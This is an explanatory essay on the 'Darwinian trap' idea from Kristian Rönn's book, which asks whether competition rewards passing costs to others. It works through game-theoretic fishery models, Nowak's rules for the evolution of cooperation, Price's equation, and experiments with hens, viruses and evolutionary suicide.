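# The Darwinian trap: whether competition rewards short-term thinking and passing costs to others, and whether markets can escape it

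## What the Darwinian trap is

The Darwinian trap is a situation in which competition rewards behaviour that leaves everyone, including the competitors, worse off in the long run. The name comes from the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn's book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024). Rönn thinks that natural selection acts on companies and countries as well as on animals, and that it is the common cause of overfished seas, poisoned mining towns, fraudulent research and nuclear arms races.

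In the podcast interview *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, from The Jim Rutt Show, Rönn gives the example of a fishing company on the Baltic Sea. If no quota limits the catch, other boats will take any fish the company leaves to breed. The company then has less to sell than its rivals and much the same costs. So they all fish as hard as they can, and by Rönn's account the fish more or less disappeared before European Union rules gave the sea a chance of recovery. Understanding this doesn't help an owner much, because one company can't preserve the fish by holding back alone.

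In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Competitors behave in different ways. The ways that bring in more money (or more offspring) become more common, because those who follow them survive, grow and attract imitators.
2. Some behaviour brings an advantage now, while part of its cost falls on others or on the future.
3. No law, price or threat to reputation cancels that advantage.
4. So the behaviour spreads, and competitors who refuse it shrink, fail or give in.
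5. Once everyone behaves this way, nobody is ahead any longer. The costs remain, and they exceed whatever the competitors gained.
6. So everyone ends up worse off, the competitors included.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 are factual claims about a particular industry or species, and any of them can be false. Step 5 is the easiest to overlook. When bakers copy each other's cheaper ovens, they also end up with nobody ahead, but people who eat bread are better off. Rönn accepts this in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, his online summary of the book, and credits self-interest in free markets with lifting billions of people out of poverty. Besides competition, the trap requires a cost that the competitor can leave out of its accounts. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

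Rönn sometimes makes the stronger claim that, when resources are limited, optimising for one thing while ignoring another means optimising against the other by default. His example is a company that makes an excellent sponge but neglects its workers and the environment. This seems too strong as a general rule. A sponge maker who doesn't care about rivers will pollute them if the clean process costs more, but not if it costs less.

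### Selection and fitness

Selection is the process by which variants that survive or copy themselves more successfully become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for it, which *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, lists as variation, differential fitness and heritability. The members of a population must differ, some of the differences must affect how well they survive and multiply, and they must pass those differences on.

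None of the conditions requires genes, or even life. In the Swedish edition of the book (Fri Tanke, 2025), Rönn compares mice with media companies. Brown mice are harder for birds of prey to spot than grey mice, so more of them live to have brown young. A media company funded by advertising may attract more readers than one that charges a subscription, and it can then expand and open subsidiaries on the same model. The comparison is weakest on the third condition, because a mouse reliably inherits its colour, but it is much less obvious that a subsidiary inherits whatever made its parent succeed.

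Fitness is the rate at which a variant increases relative to its rivals. For a firm, this means its rate of survival and growth. Small differences in growth compound over time. If two kinds of company start out equal and one grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 3, the first will be about 2.6 times as large as the second after fifty years. Because fitness is relative, a variant that shrinks by 1 per cent a year is fitter than rivals that shrink by 3 per cent, and it will take over the population even as the population dies out.

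### Hardin, Alexander and the multipolar trap

The argument is much older than its current name. Its best-known version is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Hardin started from a remark by two writers on nuclear strategy, who saw the great powers gaining weapons but losing security and thought the problem had no technical solution. He illustrated the argument with a pasture open to all, where each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but all the herders share the damage to the grass.

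Suppose an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner and does damage *c*, spread evenly over *n* herders. The owner bears only *c/n* of the damage, and so gains from adding the cow whenever *c* is less than *n*. The herders as a group lose whenever *c* is more than 1. With ten herders and damage of 3, the owner is 0.7 better off and the group is 2 worse off. The trap exists whenever *c* is between 1 and *n*, and each new herder widens that range. The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource because each user gains from taking more while all share the loss.

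In game theory, a herder who holds back is cooperating, which means giving something up in a way that benefits others. A herder defects by adding the cow while still enjoying the grass that others have spared. When every herder defects, none of them can do better by changing course alone, a state called a Nash equilibrium. Rönn calls this equilibrium inefficient because all the herders would be better off if they all held back. He finds the same pattern in the collapse of the Grand Banks cod fishery.

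Hardin came close to the evolutionary version himself. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he describes the ruin in two stages. First, the "nonangel" gains a competitive advantage over the angels. Then some of the angels see that they are losing and give up their restraint. The first stage is roughly selection, and the second is imitation under pressure. He limits the argument to an unmanaged commons, so it does not cover fishers or herders with enforceable rules.

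Rönn came to the subject through "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, which he read in 2014. He says he could not stop seeing its subject everywhere afterwards. Alexander borrowed the name of Moloch, a Canaanite god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. In one of his examples, rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. By then the foragers have no advantage, because all the surviving rats forage. Alexander calls such cases multipolar traps, in which many competitors hold power and none can set the rules for the rest.

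He also asked why things are not already as bad as they could be, and gave four reasons. Resources sometimes grow faster than the population that uses them. Physical limits stop some kinds of exploitation, because exhausted workers produce little. Companies and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. People also coordinate through governments, customs and agreements. Alexander expected technology to weaken the first three.

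*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and that niceness can win if we assume people are 95 per cent selfish instead of wholly selfish. That may be right about people, but it answers an argument from selection only if competition is weak enough for the slightly unselfish to stay in it. In Alexander's example, the rats that kept making art were outcompeted.

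### Rönn's book

Rönn studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science. His first real job, in 2013 and 2014, was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied global catastrophic risks. He told Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025) that he left partly because few people then took the risks of AI seriously, and that he went into climate policy because governments were at least trying to coordinate there. In 2014 he founded Normative, which makes software that calculates companies' carbon emissions. He now runs Lucid Computing, which develops technology to track export-controlled AI chips.

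The book opens in Picher, Oklahoma, once part of the most productive lead and zinc district in the world. The mills dumped their waste in heaps at the edge of town, some 60 metres high, and the wind blew the dust through the streets. By the 1960s the mines were empty. A study in the 1990s found raised levels of lead in the blood of 38.3 per cent of Picher's children, compared with 2 per cent in the rest of the state. Around the turn of the century the authorities offered the remaining residents money to leave, and Picher is now a ghost town. Rönn blames the pressure on companies to make a profit or go under, and doesn't think the mine managers were villains.

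He calls a pressure of this kind a Darwinian demon, and applies the term widely, to cancer cells that multiply until they kill the body, researchers who manipulate their data to get published, and small countries that cut taxes to attract capital. He distinguishes demons from what economists call perverse incentives, which somebody has usually designed. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and the rat-catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Officials were able to end that scheme because they had set it up, but no official set up the competition between lead mines.

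The counterpart is the Darwinian angel, a selection pressure towards mutually beneficial cooperation. Genes cooperate in a genome, and cells cooperate in a body. Rönn describes the history of life as a tug of war between the two kinds of pressure. He doubts that the angels are bound to win, and in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* he warns against relying on Earth's history as evidence, because observers can only study the history of a planet where they survived. He hopes to build new angels, including "reputational markets", which would score organisations by their expected effect on what people value.

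It is less clear whether the trap comes from human nature or from the incentives people face. Penguin Random House says the book is about people who are "intrinsically wired" to prefer short-term success, which would make the trap psychological. Rönn sometimes writes about innate tendencies, but most of his examples don't depend on them. If a board will replace any chief executive who misses the revenue target, a patient executive is under the same pressure as an impatient one. This is why Rönn wants to talk less about bad individuals, although he still holds people responsible for what they do.

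When Rönn posted his summary online, one reader said that many of the concepts already seemed well known. The reader asked whether the contribution was instead to make multipolar traps the central idea, treat them as the root of existential risks, and propose a way out through global supply chains. Rönn answered, "you are correct". He also writes in the book's prologue that he is an entrepreneur, not an academic, and that scholars have discussed perverse incentives, the commons and multipolar traps for years.

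Rönn chose a new name because he wanted one that described the trap and pointed to its origin in natural selection. He later said on The Jim Rutt Show that if he were writing the book again, he would probably lean towards "Moloch". A TED talk by his friend Liv Boeree had made that term better known in the meantime, and he saw no use in splitting one idea among several terms.

The evolutionary name does imply, though, that harmful behaviour can spread by selection among competitors who never chose it, such as cancer cells, which don't calculate as Hardin's herders do. Another reader of the summary asked whether Rönn was using "evolution" only as an analogy, since natural selection also explains the body's defences against cancer and why most viruses don't kill their hosts. The objection is a good one, because a theory that uses selection to explain defection must also account for the cooperation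 that selection produces.

### Harm to others and short horizons

Rönn's definitions of a demon do not quite agree. In the Fri Tanke edition, he defines it as a selection pressure towards behaviour that maximises survival in the short run and has bad consequences in the long run, without specifying who bears them. In the interview with Greenberg, he defines it as a selection pressure to behave in a way that is bad for others, and does not mention whether the harm is immediate or delayed.

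On Clearer Thinking, Rönn offered predators as his most obvious example from nature. Greenberg pointed out that a predator harms its prey without being short-sighted, since hunting may serve the predator's own group well as long as the prey doesn't die out. Rönn agreed, but said that natural selection depends only on whether a mutation helps from one generation to the next, not on its long-term effects. It can therefore favour predators that hunt so well that they exterminate their prey and starve.

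That is a reasonable argument for the claim about short horizons, but it doesn't connect that claim to the one about harm. Short-sightedness and harm to others can each occur without the other. Lions have harmed antelopes for a very long time, and a company that skips maintenance on its own machines to improve this year's profit is short-sighted but may mainly hurt itself.

The usual measure of a time horizon is the discount rate, the percentage by which a future benefit or cost counts for less with each year of delay. At 5 per cent, a clean-up bill of $1 million due in fifty years counts as about $87,000 today; at 1 per cent, it counts as about $608,000. A company with a low discount rate therefore takes distant bills seriously, as long as it has to pay them itself.

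Picher is a case of cost externalisation, which means gaining an advantage by leaving others to bear part of the cost. The harm took decades to show, but even a mine owner in 1920 who could foresee it would have had no financial reason to prevent it, because the children with lead in their blood in 1990 would be other people's and he would not have to pay for the harm. According to Rönn, the mines closed because the ore ran out. He names no company that failed because it paid to contain its waste, so the competitive pressure is his inference, and it isn't clear that the owners ended up worse off. Picher may therefore not be a Darwinian trap in the full sense.

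The Baltic fishing company does fit the full sense, since the fishers lose their own living, but its overfishing doesn't require impatience either. An owner who values a fish in thirty years as much as a fish today will still overfish now if a rival would otherwise take the catch. A sole owner of the same sea would overfish only if its discount rate were so high that it valued money now more than a living stock later.

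The two claims therefore need separate evidence. Testing the claim about harm requires checking whether competitors who pass costs to others outgrow those who don't. Testing the claim about short-term thinking requires comparing competitors who sacrifice their own later returns with those who wait for them.

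## How selection spreads harmful behaviour, and when it favours restraint

Game theorists study the conflict between individual and shared interests with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they earn less than if both had cooperated. Evolutionary biologists turn the game into a model of selection by adding the rule that the more a strategy earns, the more common it becomes. They can then work out when harmful behaviour takes over a population, and what would have to change for restraint to survive.

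### Two fishers and a quota

Suppose two fishers share a stretch of sea for a season. If both keep to a quota, each earns 3. If both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, that fisher earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

| A fisher's earnings | Partner keeps the quota | Partner overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the quota | 3 | 0 |
| Overfishes | 5 | 1 |

Let *x* be the share of quota-keepers in a large population, and suppose fishers meet at random. A quota-keeper earns 3 with probability *x* and nothing otherwise, which averages 3*x*. An overfisher earns 5 with probability *x* and 1 with probability 1 − *x*, which averages 1 + 4*x*. The difference, 1 + *x*, is always positive, so overfishers earn more on average whatever the mix.

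The average over the whole population is *x*(3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(1 + 4*x*), which simplifies to 1 + 3*x* − *x*². The replicator equation is the formula by which a strategy's share of a population grows when it earns more than the average. It multiplies the strategy's present share by the gap between its earnings and the average. For the quota-keepers this gives:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*[3*x* − (1 + 3*x* − *x*²)] = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)

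The terms *x*, 1 − *x* and 1 + *x* are all positive in any mixed population, so the minus sign means the share of quota-keepers falls until none are left. Average earnings fall with it, from 3 when everyone keeps the quota to 2.25 when half do and 1 when nobody does.

Overfishers spread fastest at the start, when they have the most quota-keepers to exploit. If they begin as 1 per cent of the population, they take about 2.5 units of time to reach half of it and another 4 to reach 99 per cent. The length of a unit depends on how strongly earnings affect survival and imitation. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of research on cancer cells, represents this effect in the general equation by a number, the strength of selection. Weaker selection slows the decline of the quota-keepers but does not reverse it.

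Selection can leave a population worse off. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that selection raises average fitness when each type has a fixed fitness. Here, though, a fisher's earnings depend on what the other fishers do, and each new overfisher lowers everyone else's earnings.

The equation covers imitation as well as survival. Taylor and Nowak (2007) point out in *Transforming the Dilemma* that reproduction in such models can be cultural, with successful individuals attracting imitators. The result supports the claim that selection can favour harm to others. It is no evidence for the claim that competition rewards short-term thinking, because the calculation does not include future income.

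The outcome also depends on the order of the payoffs. Suppose two overfishers wreck the season and each lose 1 instead of earning 1. A quota-keeper who meets an overfisher still earns nothing, which is now better than overfishing too. Quota-keepers average 3*x* as before, but overfishers average 6*x* − 1. These are equal when *x* is one third, and the population settles at that mix. Biologists call this a snowdrift game, and in such games, as Taylor and Nowak note, cooperators and defectors can coexist without any special mechanism. Rönn's claim that defectors eventually take over is false in this case. Even so, fishers at the stable mix average 1 each, no more than they earned in the first game after the overfishers had won.

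### Many boats on one sea

Most fisheries have more than two boats. The usual model for larger groups is the public goods game, which *Human cooperation* (2013) describes as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Each player decides how much money to keep and how much to pay into an account that benefits the whole group.

In a fleet of *n* boats, as among Hardin's herders, each boat bears only its own share of what happens to the stock. If keeping the quota costs a boat *c* and adds *b* to the value of the stock, the overfisher is ahead by *c* − *b/n*, and the replicator equation becomes:

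d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(*c* − *b/n*)

The trap exists whenever *b*, the total value that restraint preserves, is greater than its cost to the boat, *c*, but less than *nc*, where *n* is the number of boats. Hardin's pasture has the same trap, but it arises there from herders' calculations rather than from selection. If restraint costs 1 and preserves 3, a boat in a fleet of two gets back 1.5, so there is no trap. In a fleet of three, it gets back 1 and breaks even.

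Increasing the fleet from two boats to ten creates the trap, but increasing it from ten to a thousand adds little to the pressure to overfish, because the loss from restraint rises only from 0.7 to 0.997. A large fleet does change how easily the fishers can recognise an overfisher and respond, and several of the known ways out of the trap depend on that.

### Nowak's five rules

So Rönn's claim holds in a prisoner's dilemma with random, one-off meetings. He limits it to cases where no law or incentive enforces cooperation. But evolution has produced a good deal of cooperation without laws, and biologists have worked out several ways selection can favour it.

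In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak collected five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve. He used a simplified prisoner's dilemma, often called the donation game. A cooperator gives up *c* so that another player gains a larger amount, *b*. A defector gives nothing. Two cooperators each end up with *b* − *c*, and two defectors with 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses *c* and the defector gains *b*. Whatever the other player does, defecting leaves a player better off by *c*, so cooperation disappears unless another mechanism supports it. Each of Nowak's rules gives the smallest ratio of *b* to *c* at which cooperation can evolve under one mechanism.

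| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | What it requires if *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *b/c* > 1/*r* | *r* is relatedness, the probability that two relatives share a gene by descent | *r* above 1/3, so siblings (1/2) but not cousins (1/8) |
| Direct reciprocity | *b/c* > 1/*w* | *w* is the probability that the same two players meet again | *w* above 1/3, or more than 1.5 meetings on average |
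| Indirect reciprocity | *b/c* > 1/*q* | *q* is the probability of knowing another player's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b/c* > *k* | *k* is the average number of neighbours each player has | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | *b/c* > 1 + *n/m* | *n* is the largest size a group can reach, *m* the number of groups | fewer than 2 members per group for each group that exists, so groups of 20 need more than 10 groups |

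The oldest rule, Hamilton's rule, applies to kin. Suppose a gene makes its bearer help a relative, which reduces the bearer's reproduction by *c* and increases the relative's by *b*. The relative carries the same gene with probability *r*, so the gene spreads if *rb* exceeds *c*. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

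In Nowak's model of repeated meetings, cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating at the first meeting and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* per meeting and meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation among tit-for-tat players is therefore safe from defectors if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which rearranges to *wb* > *c*. Reputation can also protect cooperation. Cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector, so a defector among them earns only (1 − *q*)*b*, while each cooperator earns *b* − *c*.

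Under tit-for-tat, one mistaken defection can start a long run of retaliation. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c/b*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation and *c* is its cost. If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, it forgives two times in three.

Cooperation on networks and in groups doesn't require players to remember anything. On a network, cooperators can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another. The rule *b/c* > *k* holds when a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place, but Taylor and Nowak warn that other ways of replacing players can give very different results. In the model of group selection, players reproduce inside their own group. A group that reaches its maximum size may split in two, and when it does, another group picked at random dies. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often.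 Nowak's formula applies when selection is weak and groups rarely split.

The fishery differs from a donation game, where defecting gains a player *c* whoever the partner is, because overfishing gains 2 against a quota-keeper and only 1 against another overfisher. Taylor and Nowak extended the five rules to any prisoner's dilemma, so their formulas also cover the fishery. Quota-keeping can be stable if the chance of another meeting, or of knowing a partner's record, is above one half. Quota-keepers persist alongside overfishers if relatedness is above one quarter, and take over if it is above two thirds. If the fishers live in harbours of 20 boats, quota-keepers need more than 10 harbours to persist and more than 20 to take over. Networks don't help here, because overfishers win once each fisher has three or more neighbours.

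Under direct or indirect reciprocity, a population of quota-keepers is stable against overfishers, but a population of overfishers is also stable against quota-keepers. Which behaviour wins depends on how common each is at the start. If the chance of another season together is 0.6, tit-for-tat spreads in the fishery only when more than half the fishers already play it. If the chance is 0.9, a little more than one in seventeen is enough. Rönn's pessimism is therefore partly right even for repeated meetings, because a population already in the trap may need a sizeable group of cooperators to get out.

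Rönn himself uses Nowak's five rules in the last part of his online summary. He argues that kin selection works only in families, direct reciprocity only between individuals, and network reciprocity only in small groups. That leaves reputation and what he calls multi-level selection as the possible routes to global cooperation.

He seems to give up on direct reciprocity too quickly. He is right about a fleet of fifty boats, since a fisher who answers one boat's overfishing by overfishing too also hurts the other forty-eight. But when two countries trade, each can withdraw a concession from the other with little harm to anyone else. The formula depends on the chance of meeting again, which may be higher for neighbouring states than for most pairs of people.

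People cooperate well beyond their families. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reviews earlier network studies, most of which found that kinship was an important predictor of who helps whom. But the helping networks were much broader than the kinship networks.

Rönn also uses "multi-level selection" differently from Nowak. Rönn says it arises in human civilisation when a dominant power has a monopoly on violence and punishes defectors. In Nowak's model nobody punishes anyone, and cooperation spreads because some groups multiply while others die. A ruler who fines fishers for overfishing changes the payoffs of the game. Any fine above 2 would make overfishing the worse choice whatever the partner did, and a levy on the catch could do the same.

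Punishing selfish behaviour, however, can put the punishers at a disadvantage within their group, as the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson explains in a review of Richard Wrangham's book *The Goodness Paradox*. The other members benefit from the better behaviour without doing any of the punishing, so selection within the group works against the punishers as it did against the original cooperators. For example, a skipper who spends days reporting illegal catches has less time to fish than honest skippers who don't report them.

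Wilson describes a model by his former student Omar Eldakar in which players can be selfish or altruistic, and can punish or not. Altruists who punish go extinct because they bear the burden of both helping and punishing. Group selection can leave a mix of altruists who don't punish and selfish players who do, with the benefits of selfishness in effect compensating them for punishing other selfish players. Taylor and Nowak regard punishment as a third possible move in the game rather than a separate mechanism, and say it still needs direct or indirect reciprocity to support it.

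### Selection within and between groups

The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes it possible to add up selection within groups and selection between them. For groups of equal size, whose members pass on their behaviour accurately, it can take this form:

*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*W*ᵍ, *Z*ᵍ) + average of Covᵍ(*w*, *z*)

Here *Z* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Δ*Z* is the change in that share and *W* is average fitness. The first term on the right is the covariance, across groups, between a group's average fitness and its share of cooperators. It is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second term is calculated within each group and then averaged. In this term, *w* is an individual's fitness and *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. It is negative when defectors do better than the cooperators around them. Multilevel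 selection is selection acting on individuals within groups and on whole groups at the same time. Cooperation spreads when the first term outweighs the second.

In one example, two harbours have equal numbers of fishers. Nine in ten keep the quota in the first harbour, and one in ten do in the second. Fishers meet only others from their own harbour and earn the payoffs of the two-fisher game. Those who keep the quota and those who break it each multiply in proportion to what they earn.

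| | First harbour | Second harbour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota-keepers at the start | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A quota-keeper's earnings | 2.7 | 0.3 | |
| An overfisher's earnings | 4.6 | 1.4 | |
| Average earnings | 2.89 | 1.29 | 2.09 |
| Quota-keepers after one round | 84% | 2% | 59% |

The quota-keepers' share falls in both harbours but rises overall, because the first harbour has grown much more than the second. In Price's equation, the between-harbour term is 0.32 and the within-harbour term is −0.135. Their sum, 0.185, divided by the average fitness of 2.09, gives a rise of about 9 percentage points.

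This doesn't last if the harbours continue as they are. The overall share of quota-keepers reaches 64 per cent after the second round but falls to 47 per cent by the fourth, because the overfishers are taking over the first harbour too. Something has to keep renewing the differences between harbours. For example, new harbours could form from the crews of the most successful old ones. Mixing reduces those differences. If the fishers spread themselves evenly over both harbours before each round, the harbours have the same share of quota-keepers and the between-harbour term is zero.

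David Sloan Wilson and the biologist E. O. Wilson summarised the principle in 2007: "selfishness beats altruism within groups, altruistic groups beat selfish groups". What counts as a group depends on the behaviour. Wrangham cites the writer Robert Graves, who remembered that he and his school friends never cheated one another but were happy to cheat their teachers. For that behaviour, David Sloan Wilson says, the group is the circle of friends, not the school.

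Selection between groups can also favour violence against outsiders. Wilson's review discusses the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda, where researchers recorded that males had killed or fatally wounded eighteen members of neighbouring communities in ten years. The Ngogo community then expanded into the area where most of the killings had taken place. Wilson argues that, if Wrangham is right about the benefits, the killers help their whole community at some disadvantage to themselves, which makes this a case of selection between groups. A Darwinian angel that promotes cooperation within a group can therefore also promote harm to its neighbours.

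Selection between groups can't solve the largest problems on Rönn's list. Climate change, for example, affects the whole planet, and the planet isn't competing with others. With only one group, the between-group term in Price's equation is zero. Any cuts in emissions therefore have to come from countries' interests and agreements.

### Hens and viruses

Animal breeders can impose group selection directly. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who selects the individual hens that lay the most eggs may be selecting bullies that succeed at the expense of their cage-mates.

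*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment with White Leghorn chickens that began in 1982. The animal geneticist William Muir housed the daughters of each father together in one cage and selected or rejected the whole family for breeding based on how the group performed. For comparison, he kept an unselected line with about the same number of breeders and housed its hens in individual cages.

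In the second generation, 68 per cent of the selected line died within the year. By the sixth generation, 8.8 per cent did, about the same as the 9.1 per cent of unselected hens that lived alone, with no cage-mates to peck them. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and Muir called this speed his most surprising finding. He thought group selection might have made beak-trimming unnecessary.

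Egg production rose from 91 to 237 for each hen placed in a cage. Most of the increase came from hens living longer, an average of 348 days instead of 169. They also laid more often, with every 100 living hens producing an average of 68 eggs a day, up from 52. The eggs weighed the same as before.

Muir's experiment is strong evidence that selection between groups can be fast and effective, but weaker evidence that it happens in nature, because Muir did the selecting. He put relatives together and chose whole cages to breed, which stopped a bully from outbreeding its cage-mates, whereas in the wild no experimenter limits selection within the group.

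In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and three other biologists ran an experiment closer to natural conditions. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* with T4, a virus that multiplies inside the bacterium and then bursts it open, in plates with 96 small wells, each holding a separate population. The viruses could move only between neighbouring wells in one treatment, but could reach any well in the other. The researchers varied only this pattern of migration and didn't choose which viruses would multiply.

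Two kinds of virus evolved in the study, labelled prudent and rapacious. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two shared a supply of bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses dominated where migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved where it was unrestricted.

Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, including Kerr, traced the difference to a single gene, *rI*, in a follow-up study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (2010). Mutations in this gene made the virus more virulent and were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive. The mutations were more common where migration was unrestricted. The more virulent viruses entered and left their hosts quickly, but they soon wiped out the bacteria they depended on.

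The pattern of movement determines who suffers from the overuse. A rapacious virus that has killed off the bacteria in its own well leaves few descendants, and under local migration these can reach only nearby wells, which its relatives may have emptied too. If the virus can go anywhere, it keeps reaching wells full of bacteria, some of which contain prudent viruses that it can displace. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, finds broad agreement among theorists that restricted movement favours milder parasites. It describes how virulent parasites "self-shade", surrounding themselves with hosts they have already infected.

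With unrestricted migration, the virus experiment is one of the clearest examples of the Darwinian trap in biology. The winning strain spreads because it competes better, but it is less productive than the strain it replaces. With local migration, the same species competing for the same food evolves restraint, without foresight, agreements or concern for reputation. A fishing fleet that can empty the waters off one coast and move to another is in much the same position as a virus that can reach any well.

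### The dispute over group selection and kin selection

Muir's cages held sisters and half-sisters. He called his method group selection, but *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses* (Craig and Muir, 1996) also describes the hens as selected on "kin's group performance". Biologists have argued for decades about whether group selection and kin selection are two descriptions of one process.

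The case for treating them as one process is partly algebraic. Suppose that each cooperator pays *c* and adds *b* to its group, shared equally among the members, and that the groups are large. Let *B* be the variation in cooperation between groups and *V* the variation within them. In Price's equation, the between-group term is then (*b* − *c*)*B* and the within-group term is −*cV*. Cooperation spreads if their sum is positive, which rearranges to:

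*b* × *B*/(*B* + *V*) > *c*

The fraction *B*/(*B* + *V*) measures how much more alike the members of a group are than random members of the population, which is one way to define relatedness. If we call it *r*, the condition becomes Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. In the two-harbour example, *r* is 0.64, even if none of the fishers are from the same family.

In 2007, Laurent Lehmann and colleagues used inclusive fitness, a method that counts an act's effects on relatives as well as on the actor, to derive results that Nowak and Arne Traulsen had obtained from a model of group selection. They concluded that kin selection and group selection were the same process. Kin selection has the longer record of success. Birch and Okasha (2015) note that biologists have applied it widely, from the virulence of parasites to the evolution of multicellular life, although E. O. Wilson, once an enthusiast,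 changed his mind about it.

Taylor and Nowak reject the conclusion of Lehmann and colleagues. They argue that inclusive fitness is a method of calculation, and that calculating two things the same way doesn't make them the same thing. Animals that recognise their relatives can favour them in a population with no groups. Cultural groups can compete even if their members are unrelated, and it would be strange to call that kin selection. They add that the derivation by Lehmann and colleagues is valid only when defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, which is true in the donation game but not in the fishery.

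David Sloan Wilson thinks that every theory of social evolution includes selection between groups, whatever its supporters call it, because social behaviour nearly always takes place in groups much smaller than the whole population. He acknowledges that some biologists accept that the theories are equivalent and regard the choice between them as a matter of perspective.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to extending group selection to human societies. His Edge essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*, discusses the proposal that group selection equipped people to solve commons problems such as overfishing. Pinker replies that human groups, unlike genes, don't make accurate copies of themselves, so the success of a tribe or a nation is mostly not natural selection in the strict sense. People who help their group may also be looking after their own reputations.

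For Rönn's argument, Pinker's objection matters more than the question of what to call Muir's experiment. It is the same doubt about inheritance that arose with Rönn's media companies and their subsidiaries.

The two sides disagree less about the conditions for cooperation than the argument suggests. Taylor and Nowak say that all five of Nowak's mechanisms produce assortment, meaning that cooperators are more likely to cooperate with one another than with defectors. They insist only that assortment is a result whose cause still has to be explained.

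In the two-fisher game, the outcome depends on assortment, the fraction of meetings that always pair fishers of the same type while the rest are random. If that fraction is below one third, the overfishers take over as before. Between one third and one half, both types survive. Above one half, the overfishers disappear. Fishers who could choose their neighbours might get above one half, but on an open sea a quota-keeper cannot keep an overfisher out.

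## When adaptation destroys the population

When overfishers take over in the two-fisher game, average earnings fall from 3 to 1, but the fishers survive. Adaptation by natural selection can even drive the adapting population to extinction, a process called evolutionary suicide. Darwin believed that selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". In 1939 Haldane suggested that a species might become so efficient that it destroyed its food and starved, but biologists did not model the process until the 1990s.

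### Harvesting a resource to extinction

*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) models consumers that live on a single resource, much as fishers live on one stock. Members of the resource population do better at higher densities, for example because they find mates more easily, which biologists call an Allee effect. Without harvesting, the population settles at a density of 1 unless it drops below 0.125, in which case it dies out.

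The consumers differ in how hard they harvest. A rare mutant with harvesting intensity *s*′ multiplies at the rate:

*r* = *es*′*N* − *m* − *kC*

Here *N* is the density of the resource and *C* the density of consumers, *e* is the efficiency with which food becomes offspring, *m* is the ordinary death rate and *k* measures deaths from fighting or crowding. The mutant is too rare to affect *N* or *C*, so it does better than the others whenever it harvests harder than they do. Extinction then follows in five steps:

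1. A mutant that harvests a little harder gets more food and leaves more offspring.
2. Its descendants replace the other consumers.
3. Now that everyone harvests harder, the resource settles at a lower density, and the mutant's descendants have lost their advantage.
4. Another mutant harvests harder still, and it gains in the same way.
5. Eventually the resource can't replace what the consumers take. It collapses, and they starve.

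The densities below follow from the values Parvinen and Dieckmann chose for their main example.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Just above 4.28 | 0 | 0 |

As consumers harvest harder, their numbers rise at first and then fall once the intensity passes about 3, but just before extinction they are still more numerous than at intensity 1. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg regards this as typical of evolutionary suicide, in which a population dies out from a fairly high density. Species that gradually dwindle to nothing do so by a different mechanism.

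In models of this kind, selection can drive a population extinct only if the population collapses suddenly. If it dwindled smoothly towards zero, its last members would live in almost untouched surroundings. A mutant that couldn't sustain itself there couldn't spread there either, so selection would not drive the population extinct. With an Allee effect, the population is still crowded when it reaches the point of collapse, and under those conditions selection still favours individuals that harvest more.

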